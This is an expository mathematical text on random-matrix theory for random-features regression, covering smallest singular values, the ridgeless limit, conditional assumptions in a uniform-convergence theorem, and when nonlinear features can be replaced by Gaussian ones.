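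Inputs with this problem are easy to construct. Suppose one coordinate is +√n or −√n with probability 1/(2n) each, and zero otherwise. Like the others, it has mean zero and variance one. But in about 37 per cent of data sets it is zero in every example, so X has a column of zeros and its smallest singular value is zero. The eigenvalue histogram still follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, because changing one column of X changes the share of eigenvalues below any point by at most about 1/d.

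Stray eigenvalues also appear above the bulk. Cranston, Kemp and colleagues (2026), in *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data*, simulate a random-features model on 5,000 samples from four clusters. Two of the 5,000 eigenvalues of the features' dot-product matrix lie outside the range of the limiting density. The clusters cause these two, but the *activation function*, the nonlinear function each hidden unit applies, can also produce outliers by itself. Large outliers don't cause problems for an inverse, but the limiting density doesn't show them either.

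### Smallest singular values of matrices with independent entries

Zhidong Bai and Yong-Quan Yin proved in 1993 that the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n converges almost surely to (1 − √γ)² when γ is below 1 and the entries of X are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, variance one and a finite fourth moment. This is the lower edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law, so no eigenvalue lies below it in the limit. Jack Silverstein had proved the Gaussian case in 1985, and Konstantin Tikhomirov showed in 2015 that a finite variance is enough. The limit is 0.086 at γ = 0.5, 0.0026 at γ = 0.9 and 0.000025 at γ = 0.99. For γ above 1 the same theorem applies to XXᵀ with n and d swapped.

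This supplies the missing step in the derivation of the ridgeless formula σ²γ/(1 − γ), the substitution z = 0.

Bai and Yin's theorem doesn't give the probability of a bad data set at finite size. Mark Rudelson and Roman Vershynin supplied this for *subgaussian* entries, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. In *The smallest singular value of a random rectangular matrix* (2008) they prove, for an n×d matrix with d ≤ n and independent, identically distributed entries of mean zero and variance one, that

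$$P\Big(s_{\min}(X)\le \varepsilon\big(\sqrt n-\sqrt{d-1}\big)\Big)\le (C\varepsilon)^{\,n-d+1}+c^{\,n}.$$

Here s_min is the smallest singular value, and the constants C and c < 1 depend only on the tails of the entries. In the running example the exponent n − d + 1 is 101, so s_min is extremely unlikely to fall far below its usual size. The mean of 1/s_min² is finite only if the exponent exceeds 2, which is why Belkin and colleagues' mean risk is finite for d up to n − 2 but not at d = n − 1.

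For square matrices the exponent is 1 and √n − √(n − 1) is about 1/(2√n), so s_min is typically of order 1/√n. Rudelson and Vershynin proved the square case first, in *The Littlewood-Offord Problem and invertibility of random matrices*. Assuming only that the entries have a bounded fourth moment, they show that for any δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that s_min falls below ε/√n with probability at most δ when n is large. If the entries are subgaussian, this probability is at most Cε + cⁿ. *The least singular value of a random square matrix is O(n^{-1/2})* (2008) proves a matching upper bound on s_min.

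The smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX is therefore of order 1/n, and it alone adds a multiple of σ²n to the ridgeless risk. For Gaussian entries, its median is about 0.3/n under Alan Edelman's 1988 limiting distribution. At n = d = 200 and σ² = 0.25, it contributes at least 168 to the risk in half of all data sets.

The cⁿ term is needed because matrices with discrete entries can be exactly singular. A 2×2 matrix of random signs is singular half the time, and in an n×n sign matrix any two given rows are equal with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

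The smallest singular value of X is its distance to the nearest singular matrix. The proof studies a related distance, from one column of X to the span of the others. In the square case, let a be a unit vector perpendicular to that span. The distance is then the absolute value of Σ aᵢξᵢ, where the ξᵢ are the entries of the remaining column. If these are Gaussian, the sum is a standard Gaussian variable, and it lies within ε of zero with probability at most 0.8ε. If they are random signs, the probability depends on the arithmetic structure of a, and this is the hard part of the proof. For a = (1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2 the sum is exactly zero half the time, and for a = (1, …, 1)/√n it is zero with probability about 0.8/√n when n is even.

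So the proof must show that the perpendicular to a random hyperplane has no such pattern. Rudelson and Vershynin measure this with the *least common denominator*, roughly the smallest multiplier that brings all coordinates of a close to whole numbers. It is about √n for the evenly spread vector, but for the perpendicular to n − 1 random columns it is exponentially large in n, except with exponentially small probability. The sum then behaves almost like a Gaussian one.

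These theorems depend on independent entries. In a matrix of nonlinear features, each row contains many functions of the same input, so the theorems don't apply directly.

### Sending the penalty to zero

A lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue also settles whether one may take λ → 0 before or after n → ∞. Suppose γ is below 1 and every eigenvalue of XᵀX/n is at least c. Comparing the sums term by term, the variance at penalty λ differs from the ridgeless variance by at most

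$$\frac{2\sigma^2\gamma}{c^2}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{n},$$

and the squared bias is at most r²(λ/n)²/c². These bounds don't depend on n once λ/n is fixed, so the curve for a tiny penalty stays close to the ridgeless curve at every size, and the two limits can trade places.

The factor multiplying λ/n depends heavily on c. With σ² = 0.25, it is about 34 at γ = 0.5 and about 65,000 at γ = 0.9. The bound is crude, since the limiting formula has a slope of about −2 at γ = 0.5 and −450 at γ = 0.9, but any fixed bound is enough to exchange the limits.

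Without such a c, exchanging the limits can fail. Take the single eigenvalue equal to 1/n again. For fixed λ/n, it contributes at most σ²/λ² to the variance, which tends to zero because λ grows with n. Its contribution therefore vanishes if n goes to infinity first and λ/n goes to zero second. If λ = 0 from the start, it contributes σ² at every n, so the two orders give limits that differ by σ².

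Mei and Montanari obtain their ridgeless curve for random features by taking the limits in the safe order, with the dimensions going to infinity before the ridge penalty goes to zero. They conjecture that the reverse order gives the same curve. For p > n, the conjecture would follow from a positive lower bound on the smallest singular value of the feature matrix.

### A theorem that lists what it assumes

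Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, show what happens when authors make such gaps explicit. They study *uniform convergence*, the classical way of guaranteeing that a trained model generalises. It bounds the difference between test error and training error for every rule in a class at once, so the bound holds for whichever rule training selects. Large networks can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well, but classical bounds for them are often too large to be useful. Yang and colleagues ask exactly how large the bounds are in the random-features model.

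They draw the inputs and the p inner weight vectors uniformly from a sphere, and the target is linear plus noise. Let a be the vector of trained second-layer weights, and let its budget be A, meaning (p/d)‖a‖² ≤ A. They compare three quantities:

- U(A) is the largest value of test error minus training error over all weights within the budget.
- T(A) is the largest test error over the weights within the budget that fit the training data exactly.
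- R is the test error of the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly.

If the budget is large enough to include that shortest vector, then R ≤ T(A) ≤ U(A).

The budget is a fixed multiple of the smallest one that allows an exact fit, and p/d goes to infinity after the other limits. With noisy data, that smallest budget grows in proportion to n/d. The classical bound U then grows like √(n/d), while T stays constant and the excess risk falls like d/n. Without noise, U, T and R fall like (n/d)^(−1/2), (n/d)^(−1) and (n/d)^(−2). Restricting uniform convergence to exact fits therefore helps a lot but still misses the true rate. The exponents come from fitting straight lines to the formulas on logarithmic axes, so they are numerical findings even where the formulas are proved.

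The formulas come from a quadratic maximisation. Replace the budget by a price η per unit of squared length. Yang and colleagues call it λ, but it isn't a ridge penalty. They prove that U(A) is the minimum over η ≥ 0 of ηA plus the largest value of

$$\text{test error} - \text{training error} - \tfrac pd\,\eta\,\|a\|^2 .$$

Let C be the p×p matrix of average products of features on new inputs, and Ĉ the same average over the n training inputs. The quadratic part of the expression is aᵀM(η)a, with

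$$M(\eta) = C - \hat C - \tfrac pd\,\eta I .$$

The maximum is finite only if M(η) has no positive eigenvalues. If all its eigenvalues are negative, the maximum can be written using the inverse of M(η). In ridge regression, the matrix to invert is a positive matrix plus λI, so its eigenvalues are at least λ and it is always invertible. Here, C and Ĉ are both positive, but their difference can have eigenvalues of either sign. When p exceeds n, Ĉ is zero on a subspace of dimension at least p − n, where the difference is just C.

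To handle this, their *Assumption 4* requires that, for every fixed η above some threshold, all eigenvalues of M(η) lie below a fixed negative number with high probability. For T, the same condition applies to C − (p/d)ηI, restricted to the weight vectors that have no effect on the training predictions. The smallest singular value of the feature matrix must also be at least some fixed ε > 0, which requires p > n.

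*Assumption 5* concerns the derivatives of a log-determinant. The answer involves traces of inverse matrices multiplied by other matrices, which one can obtain from such derivatives because d(log det B) = Tr(B⁻¹ dB). Yang and colleagues build a block matrix B that depends on five parameters q and define G_d as 1/d times the log-determinant of B − iuI. The imaginary shift iu keeps every eigenvalue at least u away from zero, as λ does in ridge regression. Assumption 5 states that one may exchange the limit d → ∞ with the first and second derivatives in q as u → 0, and that the random derivatives at u = 0 converge to the result.

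They call both assumptions technical and believe that others can derive them from more natural conditions, but leave the proofs to future work because these would need new random-matrix theory. They also remark that papers with heuristic derivations often need the same assumptions without stating them. Many calculations do invert a matrix and differentiate a limiting free energy without justifying either step. The paper's main result is a theorem conditional on its stated assumptions.

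### When limits and derivatives can be exchanged

As with products of two resolvents, convergence of G_d doesn't by itself imply convergence of its derivatives. For example, sin(dq)/d tends to zero as d grows, but its slope does not.

Convexity often rules out such wiggles. The slope of a convex function at q lies between the slopes of the chords from q to q − h and from q to q + h. Chord slopes depend only on the function's values, so they converge when the function does. Letting h shrink then shows that the derivatives converge to the limit's derivative wherever the limit is differentiable. The argument does not apply to sin(dq)/d, which is not convex because its second derivative oscillates between −d and d.

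Convexity justifies two derivative steps from earlier calculations. In the replica method, log Z is convex in any parameter that multiplies a term of the energy, since its second derivative is a variance. In the ridge calculation, the squared bias came from differentiating the resolvent G_J with respect to J. For positive λ, the quadratic form w₀ᵀG_Jw₀ is convex in J, so its derivative converges too.

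Yang and colleagues' block matrix B has both positive and negative eigenvalues, and its log-determinant need not be convex or concave in all five parameters. A convexity argument may therefore not give the limits of its derivatives, including the second derivatives they need, but good conditioning can. They quote a result of Mei and Montanari that gives the limits of G_d and its first two derivatives at any fixed u > 0, and say that a simple change to the proof extends it to the parameter values they need. It remains to take u → 0. If no eigenvalue of B lies within δ of zero, the inverses of B − iuI and B differ by at most u/δ², uniformly in d. Their traces then differ by at most a constant multiple of u/δ², so the limits d → ∞ and u → 0 can be exchanged. Assumption 4 provides such a δ through the standard formula for inverting a block matrix. Assumption 5 therefore appears to follow from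 Assumption 4, which leaves conditioning as the open question.

### How much of the curve the assumption carries

Assumption 4 on M(η) is easy to prove for large η. Dropping Ĉ from M(η) can only raise its eigenvalues, so they are all negative once (p/d)η exceeds the largest eigenvalue of C. The difficulty is in determining how small η can be while the assumption still holds.

One of their plots uses p/d = 2.5, n/d = 1.5, no noise, and the ReLU activation max(x, 0). If we ignore the activation's mean, C is close to ¼ΘΘᵀ/d + 0.091 I, where the rows of Θ are the inner weight vectors. The largest eigenvalue of ΘΘᵀ/d tends to (1 + √2.5)², or 6.66, so the largest eigenvalue of C is about 1.76. The norm bound therefore works for η above 1.76/2.5, or about 0.70, but the plotted curves go down to η = 0.426 for U and 0.21 for T.

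Solving their equations at η = 0.70 translates this into budgets:

| Quantity | Budgets plotted | Budgets covered by the norm bound |
|---|---|---|
| U(A) | 0 to 15 | 0 to about 0.5 |
| T(A) | 6.4 to 15 | 6.4 to about 7.0 |

The shortest exact fit needs a budget of 6.4. A smaller budget contains no exact fit, so U(A) gives no information about R. At A = 6.4, the corresponding η is about 0.44, below 0.70. So in this example, every value of U that bounds the error of an exact fit relies on the unproved part of Assumption 4. The proof for T also needs the lower bound on the feature matrix's smallest singular value.

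Strictly, the theorem does not cover this plot, including the simulations shown alongside the curves (p = 500, n = 300, d = 200, 20 draws), because it requires a twice-differentiable activation with mean zero. The plot uses ReLU, which has a kink, and does not centre it. Smoothing and centring the activation would change the numbers only slightly.

### Nonlinear features and kernels

A nonlinear activation can make the ridgeless limit safer than it is for linear regression. Suppose the activation has been shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one on Gaussian inputs, and let b² be the share of that variance due to its best linear approximation. If the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, the nonlinear remainders at different inputs are nearly uncorrelated, so they add about 1 − b² to the diagonal of the kernel matrix and little elsewhere. This acts like a ridge penalty of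 about 1 − b², which is about 0.27 for ReLU and zero for a linear activation.

This describes infinitely many features, but with finite p the matrix of dot products between feature vectors is an average over p random features, and sampling spreads its eigenvalues again. Two papers bound the smallest eigenvalue for nearly perpendicular inputs and Gaussian inner weights. *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (Wang, Wu and Fan, 2024) treats the proportional limit, and *Deformed Semicircle Law and Concentration of Nonlinear Random Matrices* (Wang and Zhu, 2021) treats wider networks and also the neural tangent kernel.

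| Matrix | Width p | Activation | Lower bound as n grows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, Wang and colleagues | p/n fixed and above 1 | Smooth, with an average second derivative of zero | (1 − √(n/p))²(1 − b²) | 0.007 for the error function at p = 2n |
| Features, Wang and Zhu | Much larger than n | Nonlinear, including ReLU | Variance left after removing the best cubic approximation | 0.033 for ReLU |
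| Tangent kernel, Wang and Zhu | Much larger than log n | Nonlinear, including ReLU | The same, for the activation's derivative and a quadratic approximation | 0.27 for ReLU |

The bound in the top row follows from a theorem of Wang and colleagues that the feature matrix has no outlying eigenvalues when the input matrix has none. They prove that the leave-one-out errors are only weakly correlated, a step that Stark and Dörnemann repaired for ridge regression. They also extend the deterministic equivalent to every point away from the limiting spectrum, which for p > n includes zero, where the ridgeless resolvent is evaluated.

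That comes close to proving Mei and Montanari's conjecture for p > n, and it covers the singular-value part of Assumption 4 for a similar model. The conjecture, however, concerns inner weights drawn from a sphere and a wider class of activations. The condition on the second derivative holds for odd functions such as tanh but excludes ReLU. The theorem gives less for p < n, because the n×n matrix of dot products then has at least n − p zero eigenvalues, and a stray eigenvalue close to zero would not count as an outlier.

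Wang and Zhu also state their bound at finite size. The feature bound holds with probability at least 1 − 4e⁻²ⁿ, but it is reduced by a term of order √(n/p) with an unspecified constant, so it is informative only when p is a large multiple of n. When the bound is positive, it keeps the smallest eigenvalue away from zero, so they can compare random-features regression with kernel regression at λ = 0 as well as at positive λ. The tangent kernel needs far less width because it uses gradients with respect to all the inner weights. There are about pd of these, and pd can exceed n even when p is tiny. They exclude linear activations, for which the smallest eigenvalue is that of the inputs' dot-product matrix and can be zero.

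Hu and colleagues use the same diagonal effect when n and p grow as different powers of d. If p is much larger than n, the dot-product matrix of the features concentrates around its average over the inner weights, and the high-degree part of the activation contributes nearly a multiple of the identity. *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (2021) gives general conditions for such results, namely that the kernel's eigenvalues do not decay too quickly and that the high-degree part of the kernel has a nearly constant diagonal. *Overparameterized random feature regression with nearly orthogonal data* (2022) bounds one kernel by a constant multiple of another, and the same constant works for every λ ≥ 0, so this comparison needs no separate ridgeless argument.

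Another proof, in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (2023), shows that the smallest eigenvalue of the unnormalised dot-product matrix grows at least in proportion to the number of features. It discards any feature whose values on the training set are too large, which can only lower the smallest eigenvalue, and then applies standard concentration inequalities to the bounded features that remain.

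Inputs that are far from perpendicular are harder. For m directions, *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements* (2026) gives a lower bound of order θ³/(log m)^(3/2) on the smallest eigenvalue of the ReLU kernel matrix with infinitely many features, where θ reflects how well separated the directions are. The kernel matrix is a weighted sum of entrywise powers of the inputs' dot-product matrix. The k-th power is close to the identity once k exceeds about (log m)/θ², because raising the off-diagonal entries to a high power makes them tiny. The weights fall like k^(−5/2), so their sum beyond that point is of order θ³/(log m)^(3/2). The paper does not prove that this rate is optimal.

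These theorems all bound a positive matrix from below, but Assumption 4 also requires an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of C − Ĉ. That eigenvalue depends on how the training average Ĉ deviates from C in every direction at once. None of the theorems provides this upper bound for η below the norm bound, so that part of Yang and colleagues' theorem may still be conditional.

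## When can nonlinear features be replaced by Gaussian ones?

The replica calculation relied on an example's projections onto weight vectors being jointly Gaussian. In the random-features model, an input x enters only through its p features σ(θ_j·x), where σ is the activation function and θ₁, …, θ_p are the frozen inner weight vectors, scaled here to a length of about one. A weighted sum of these features is a nonlinear function of the d Gaussian coordinates of x, so the replica integral no longer has a closed form.

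Random-matrix derivations for ridge regression require only that quadratic forms in the feature vector concentrate. But we can't evaluate the resulting formula without knowing the eigenvalues of the features' p×p covariance matrix. For other losses there is no resolvent, and the main rigorous tools, such as comparison theorems for the minima of Gaussian processes, apply only to Gaussian vectors.

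*Gaussian equivalence* would remove all these obstacles. It is the claim that replacing the features with Gaussian variables of the same mean and covariance does not change the training or test error in the limit.

### Splitting the activation

Let the input coordinates be independent standard Gaussian variables. Each θ_j·x is then close to a standard Gaussian variable z, and we can split the activation into a constant, a linear part and a remainder r:

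$$\sigma(z) = \mu_0 + \mu_1 z + r(z), \qquad \mu_0 = \langle\sigma(z)\rangle,\quad \mu_1 = \langle z\,\sigma(z)\rangle,\quad \mu_\star^2 = \langle\sigma(z)^2\rangle - \mu_0^2 - \mu_1^2 .$$

The angle brackets denote averages over z. The remainder has mean zero and variance μ⋆², and it is uncorrelated with z.

ReLU is zero for negative z, so ⟨zσ(z)⟩ and ⟨σ(z)²⟩ are both half of ⟨z²⟩ = 1, which gives μ₁ = 1/2. Similarly, μ₀ = ⟨|z|⟩/2 = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. Therefore μ⋆² = 1/2 − 1/(2π) − 1/4 ≈ 0.091, and μ⋆ ≈ 0.301.

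To see why the remainder behaves like noise, expand it in *Hermite polynomials*: He₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, He₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6 and so on. They have variance one and are uncorrelated with each other. If μ_k = ⟨σ(z)He_k(z)⟩ and ρ = θ_i·θ_j, the covariance of two features' remainders is

$$\langle r(\theta_i\cdot x)\, r(\theta_j\cdot x)\rangle = \mu_2^2\rho^2 + \mu_3^2\rho^3 + \dots$$

Two random directions in d dimensions have a dot product of about 1/√d. At d = 200 that is 0.07, and for ReLU μ₂² = 1/(4π) ≈ 0.080, so two remainders have a covariance of about 0.0004 against a variance of 0.091. Remainders of different features are therefore almost uncorrelated with each other, and they are exactly uncorrelated with every linear part. Gaussian equivalence treats them as independent noise:

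$$\sigma(\theta_j\cdot x)\;\longrightarrow\;\mu_0 + \mu_1\,\theta_j\cdot x + \mu_\star\,\zeta_j ,$$

with a fresh standard Gaussian ζ_j for every example and feature. If the rows of Θ are the inner weight vectors, the covariance matrix becomes μ₁²ΘΘᵀ + μ⋆²I. For random weights, its eigenvalues follow a shifted Marchenko–Pastur law.

The two kinds of feature vector remain very different. The true remainder is a fixed function of x, with no randomness of its own. When p exceeds d, the true feature vectors lie on a curved d-dimensional surface, while the Gaussian ones fill all p dimensions. Gaussian equivalence is only the claim that a linear model trained on either kind has the same errors.

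### Hu and Lu's theorem

For ridge regression, random-matrix theory could confirm the equivalence directly. For other losses it was a conjecture that several papers had already built on, among them a replica calculation for general convex losses. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved it under these assumptions:

- The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and n, d and p grow in fixed proportion.
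- The inner weights are independent Gaussian variables.
- The label is a function of a single projection x·ξ, where ξ is a fixed unit vector.
- The loss is convex and three times differentiable in the prediction. This covers the squared and logistic losses but not the hinge loss, which has a kink.
- The penalty is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola.
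- The activation is odd, with three bounded derivatives.

Hu and Lu's proof covers only odd activations, but one of their two simulations uses ReLU, which is not odd. With 200 input dimensions and 600 samples, the ReLU model and its Gaussian counterpart already had nearly the same training and test errors. They call the restriction a limitation of their proof and expect the equivalence to hold more widely.

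The proof relies on a central limit theorem. For a fixed weight vector a, the prediction on a random input, (1/√p) Σ a_jσ(θ_j·x), and x·ξ are approximately jointly Gaussian, with the covariance that the Gaussian features would give. An earlier paper had shown this, and Hu and Lu use *Stein's method* to reprove it with an explicit error bound. The average ⟨ψ′(s) − sψ(s)⟩ is zero for every well-behaved function ψ only if s is a standard Gaussian variable, so the method measures the distance to a Gaussian by how far this average is from zero.

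The bound depends on the inner weight vectors being nearly perpendicular and on no entry of a being too large. If a had only one nonzero entry, for example, the prediction would be proportional to tanh of a Gaussian variable, which is not Gaussian. Proving that trained weights have no large entries was one of the harder steps.

The central limit theorem alone doesn't justify the replacement, because it applies to weights that don't depend on the example, and trained weights depend on their training examples. In ridge regression, the leave-one-out identity gives the fitted value at a training point as (s + κy)/(1 + κ), where y is the point's label and s is the prediction of a model trained without that point. If the labels are random signs, the fitted value is a Gaussian variable plus an independent ±κ/(1 + κ), so it is not Gaussian even when the features are. Hu and Lu's histograms for logistic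 regression show the same effect, which grows as the penalty shrinks.

### Swapping one example at a time

Hu and Lu therefore compare whole training problems, adapting a technique from Lindeberg's 1922 proof of the central limit theorem. They start with n examples that all have nonlinear features and replace the feature vectors with Gaussian ones, one example at a time. If each swap changes the expected training error by much less than 1/n, the total change over n swaps tends to zero, so the expected training error has the same limit with nonlinear and Gaussian features.

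To bound one swap, remove example k altogether. Let a₋ₖ be the weights fitted to the remaining examples and H the matrix of second derivatives of their objective. Putting back an example with feature vector φ and label y raises the minimum of the objective by approximately

$$\min_z\Big[\ell(z;y) + \frac{(s-z)^2}{2\gamma}\Big], \qquad s = \frac{\varphi\cdot a_{-k}}{\sqrt p},\qquad \gamma = \frac{\varphi^\top H^{-1}\varphi}{p}.$$

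Here z is the new fitted value at the example. Moving z away from s worsens the fit to everything else, which adds (s − z)²/(2γ) to the objective. For the loss (z − y)²/2, the minimum is (y − s)²/(2(1 + γ)), and γ takes the place of the quadratic form xᵀG₋ᵢx in the Sherman–Morrison identity. For other losses the formula is approximate, because the second derivatives change as the weights move, but the error is of order 1/√p up to logarithmic factors.

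The increase depends on the new example only through s, γ and y. The quadratic form γ concentrates around the same value for both kinds of features because their covariances agree. Since a₋ₖ doesn't depend on example k, the central limit theorem applies, and s and y have nearly the same joint distribution in both cases. Each swap therefore changes the expected minimum by about 1/√p. The training error is the minimum divided by p, so it changes by about p^(−3/2) per swap. Since n is a fixed multiple of p, the total change over n swaps is of order 1/√p, again up to logarithms.

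The test error depends on the fitted weights through two numbers, the variance of the prediction and its covariance with x·ξ. Hu and Lu add small multiples of these quantities to the training objective, much as we added the term JΣ to the resolvent to derive the bias. Each quantity is then the derivative of the minimum with respect to its multiplier. The minimum is concave in the multipliers, so the previous section's convexity argument gives the limits of these derivatives. Hu and Lu have to assume that the minimum has a differentiable limit and that the prediction variance is non-zero, but only for the Gaussian model, where one can check both with Gaussian tools. The equivalence of training errors doesn't need these assumptions.

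### Losses that are not convex

Swapping examples in this way relies on the minimiser moving only a little at each step, which strong convexity guarantees. Saeed and Montanari (2026) do not assume convexity in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization* (first version 2022). They start with two problems in which Gaussian replacement fails.

In one of them, each feature vector has a single nonzero coordinate, equal to ±√p, and every weight must be +1/√p or −1/√p. All predictions are then +1 or −1, so if the loss is the absolute value of the prediction, the training error is exactly 1. With Gaussian features of the same mean and covariance, the training error is at most about √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. In the other problem, the features are independent random signs, the weight vector has length one, and the loss is zero at predictions of ±1. Putting all the weight on one feature gives a training error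 of zero. With Gaussian features, the training error stays above a positive constant once n/p is large enough.

The features are strongly dependent in the first problem and independent in the second, so dependence is not the cause. In both, the best weight vectors produce predictions that aren't Gaussian. Saeed and Montanari define a *domain of Gaussianity* as a set of weight vectors for which the prediction on a random example is uniformly close to Gaussian. Their main theorem says that if all the allowed weight vectors lie in such a domain, the smallest training error has the same limit as with Gaussian features. It assumes that

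- n and p are of the same order,
- the allowed weight vectors have bounded length,
- predictions have subgaussian tails,
- the penalty changes at a bounded rate on bounded sets, and
- the loss satisfies similar continuity and growth conditions.

If the labels depend on projections of the features, the weight vectors that define those projections must lie in the domain too.

Their proof changes all the examples at once, using the features (sin t)X + (cos t)G, which go from Gaussian at t = 0 to non-Gaussian at t = π/2. A non-convex objective can have several minima, so the minimiser may jump as t increases even though the minimum value changes continuously. They therefore replace the minimum with a differentiable approximation and track its value using an average over a Gibbs distribution, as in the replica method.

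For random features, the domain consists of weight vectors of bounded length whose entries are all at most a constant multiple of p^(−α) in absolute value, for some fixed α > 0. The activation must have mean zero and three bounded derivatives, but it need not be odd. The corollary formally applies to training restricted to this set. When p exceeds n by a fixed factor and there is no penalty, the restriction is harmless as long as some minimiser has bounded length, because infinitely many weight vectors make the same predictions on the training data and the shortest of them has only small entries.

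The two models also agreed closely in a simulation with a non-convex loss, 200 samples and tanh activation. Saeed and Montanari measured the largest weight in this simulation, and it satisfied the condition even though they had not imposed it.

For the test error, they give several sufficient conditions on the Gaussian model. One is a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty, provided the Gaussian model's errors converge. Another is that all weight vectors with nearly minimal training error have nearly the same test error. A separate theorem covers models that can fit the data exactly. If the Gaussian model's smallest test error among near-exact fits changes continuously as the fit becomes exact, then the smallest test error is the same for both kinds of features. The same holds for the largest test error. Neither result determines which near-exact fit a training algorithm will find.

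### Several frozen layers

A *deep random-features model* passes the input through several layers of frozen random weights and trains only the last layer. In *Precise Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Random Feature Models*, Bosch, Panahi and Hassibi (2023) replace each layer by a linear map plus noise. The constants change from layer to layer because each layer's outputs have a different variance. With the error function as the activation, the first layer's outputs have variance 0.465, of which 0.040 is noise. The second layer's outputs have variance 0.320, of which 0.280 comes from the part that is linear in the original input, 0.026 is noise passed on from the first layer, and 0.013 is noise added by the second.

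Hu and Lu fix the inner weights and average over random inputs, whereas Bosch and colleagues fix the inputs and average over random weights. Their inputs need only be nearly perpendicular to one another and not too aligned as a group. They replace one feature at a time with a Gaussian one, in a reformulation of the training problem that has one unknown per example. They also prove that if a layer's inputs have the required properties, its outputs do too, so they can replace the layers one by one. These replacements change the expected training error by at most order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes Gaussian weights, layer widths proportional to n, an odd and smooth activation, a smooth and strongly convex penalty, and a loss with a slight curvature that may shrink like 1/n. For the test error, they treat the squared loss and a target that is linear in the last layer's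 features.

Schröder and colleagues proved a similar result for ridge regression, again for targets that share the model's frozen layers. Their activations must be Lipschitz-continuous and have mean zero at each layer, but need not be odd or smooth. They conjecture that the equivalence also holds for other convex losses and for targets with a different network architecture. Their conjecture agreed very well with simulations in 1,000 dimensions for ridge and logistic regression.

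### Failure when n and p grow like d²

All the random-features theorems above take n and p proportional to d. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, study n and p of order d², where a model can learn quadratic functions of the input.

When p is proportional to d², the remainder no longer acts entirely as noise. The covariances of its quadratic parts are of order 1/d and vary from pair to pair by a similar amount. A symmetric p×p matrix of random entries of size 1/d has eigenvalues of order √p/d, which vanish when p is proportional to d but not when p is proportional to d². The Gaussian model therefore has to keep the quadratic part of the activation. It replaces each of the d(d + 1)/2 quadratic Hermite polynomials of the input with its own Gaussian variable and treats only the parts of degree three and above as noise. For ReLU, the quadratic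 part accounts for 0.080 of the 0.091 in μ⋆², leaving 0.011 as noise.

For ridge regression this version of Gaussian equivalence is correct, which fits the proof by Hu and colleagues for polynomial scaling. Wen and colleagues show that it can fail for other losses when the target is *single-index*, meaning that it depends on x only through one projection u·x. Their example skips the random features and regresses directly on all the quadratic polynomials. Any linear combination of these can be written with a symmetric matrix B as

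$$\frac{x^\top B x - \mathrm{Tr}\,B}{\sqrt2} = \sum_i b_i\,\frac{g_i^2-1}{\sqrt2},$$

where the b_i are the eigenvalues of B and the g_i are independent standard Gaussian variables. Scale B so that the squares of the b_i add up to 1. If every b_i is small, the sum is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. If B = uuᵀ, only one term remains, a shifted and rescaled chi-squared variable. The fourth moment distinguishes the two cases. It is 3 + 12Σb_i⁴, so it is 15 for the single-index target and close to 3, the Gaussian value, when the eigenvalues are spread out.

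Now fit ridge regression to noiseless labels from a target with matrix B⋆. The fitted matrix is approximately αB⋆ plus a part whose eigenvalues all vanish as d grows. On a new input the prediction is therefore

$$\alpha\, t + \delta\, g ,$$

where t is the target's value, g is an independent standard Gaussian variable and δ is the length of the extra part. For B⋆ = uuᵀ, t is ((u·x)² − 1)/√2, so the chi-squared component of the target survives in the fitted output.

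When n is half the number of quadratic features and the penalty is close to zero, the ridge formulas for γ = 2 give α = 1/2 and δ = 1/2. The mean squared error is then (1 − α)² + δ² = 0.5 whatever the distribution of t, so Gaussian equivalence gives the right squared error. It gives the wrong classification error when we predict only the sign of t, even though the Gaussian model has the right means and covariances. If t were Gaussian, the prediction would have the wrong sign with probability (1/π) arctan(δ/α), which is 25 per cent. With the chi-squared t, numerical integration gives 28.7 per cent.

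Replacing nonlinear features by Gaussian ones is also harder to justify when the training loss is not the squared loss. Ridge regression uses the data only through averages of products of features with each other and with the labels, but the minimiser of another loss depends on the whole joint distribution of labels and features.

Wen and colleagues tested the four combinations of losses with ReLU features, d = 50 and n = 1,250. They compared a single-index target with a polynomial that has random coefficients but the same degrees and the same size in each degree. The Gaussian model predicts the same errors for both targets.

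| Training loss | Test loss | Gaussian prediction, random polynomial | Gaussian prediction, single-index target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Squared | Correct | Correct |
| Squared | Share of wrong signs | Correct | Wrong |
| Hinge | Squared | Correct | Wrong |
| Hinge | Share of wrong signs | Correct | Wrong |

Other authors had already found that the replacement can fail when the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Here the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, so the failure comes from the target's structure. This failure also fits Saeed and Montanari's explanation, because the fitted weights include the component αuuᵀ and so lie outside the domain of Gaussianity.

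### Keeping the signal direction

The repair is to leave the target's direction alone and replace only the rest. Write s = u·x, and let r₁ and r₂ be the vectors with entries θ_j·u and (θ_j·u)². The *conditional Gaussian model* for a single-index target uses the feature vector

$$\mu_0 1 + \mu_1 r_1\, s + \mu_2 r_2\,\mathrm{He}_2(s) + \text{a Gaussian vector independent of } s ,$$

and the label is computed from the same s. The term with He₂(s) is the only non-Gaussian one. The squared length of r₂ is about 3p/d², because (θ_j·u)⁴ averages about 3/d². With p proportional to d this length vanishes, which is why a single-index target caused no trouble for Hu and Lu. With p proportional to d² it stays of order one.

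If the target depends on k directions, the model keeps k(k + 1)/2 quadratic polynomials of them. The target may also involve a fixed number of higher-degree polynomials of the input, if each has a nearly Gaussian fourth moment. Nualart and Peccati proved that a standardised polynomial built only from Hermite terms of one fixed degree converges to a Gaussian variable exactly when its fourth moment converges to 3. If k = 0 and the target consists only of these nearly Gaussian polynomials, the conditional model reduces to the ordinary Gaussian one, which explains the column for random polynomials.

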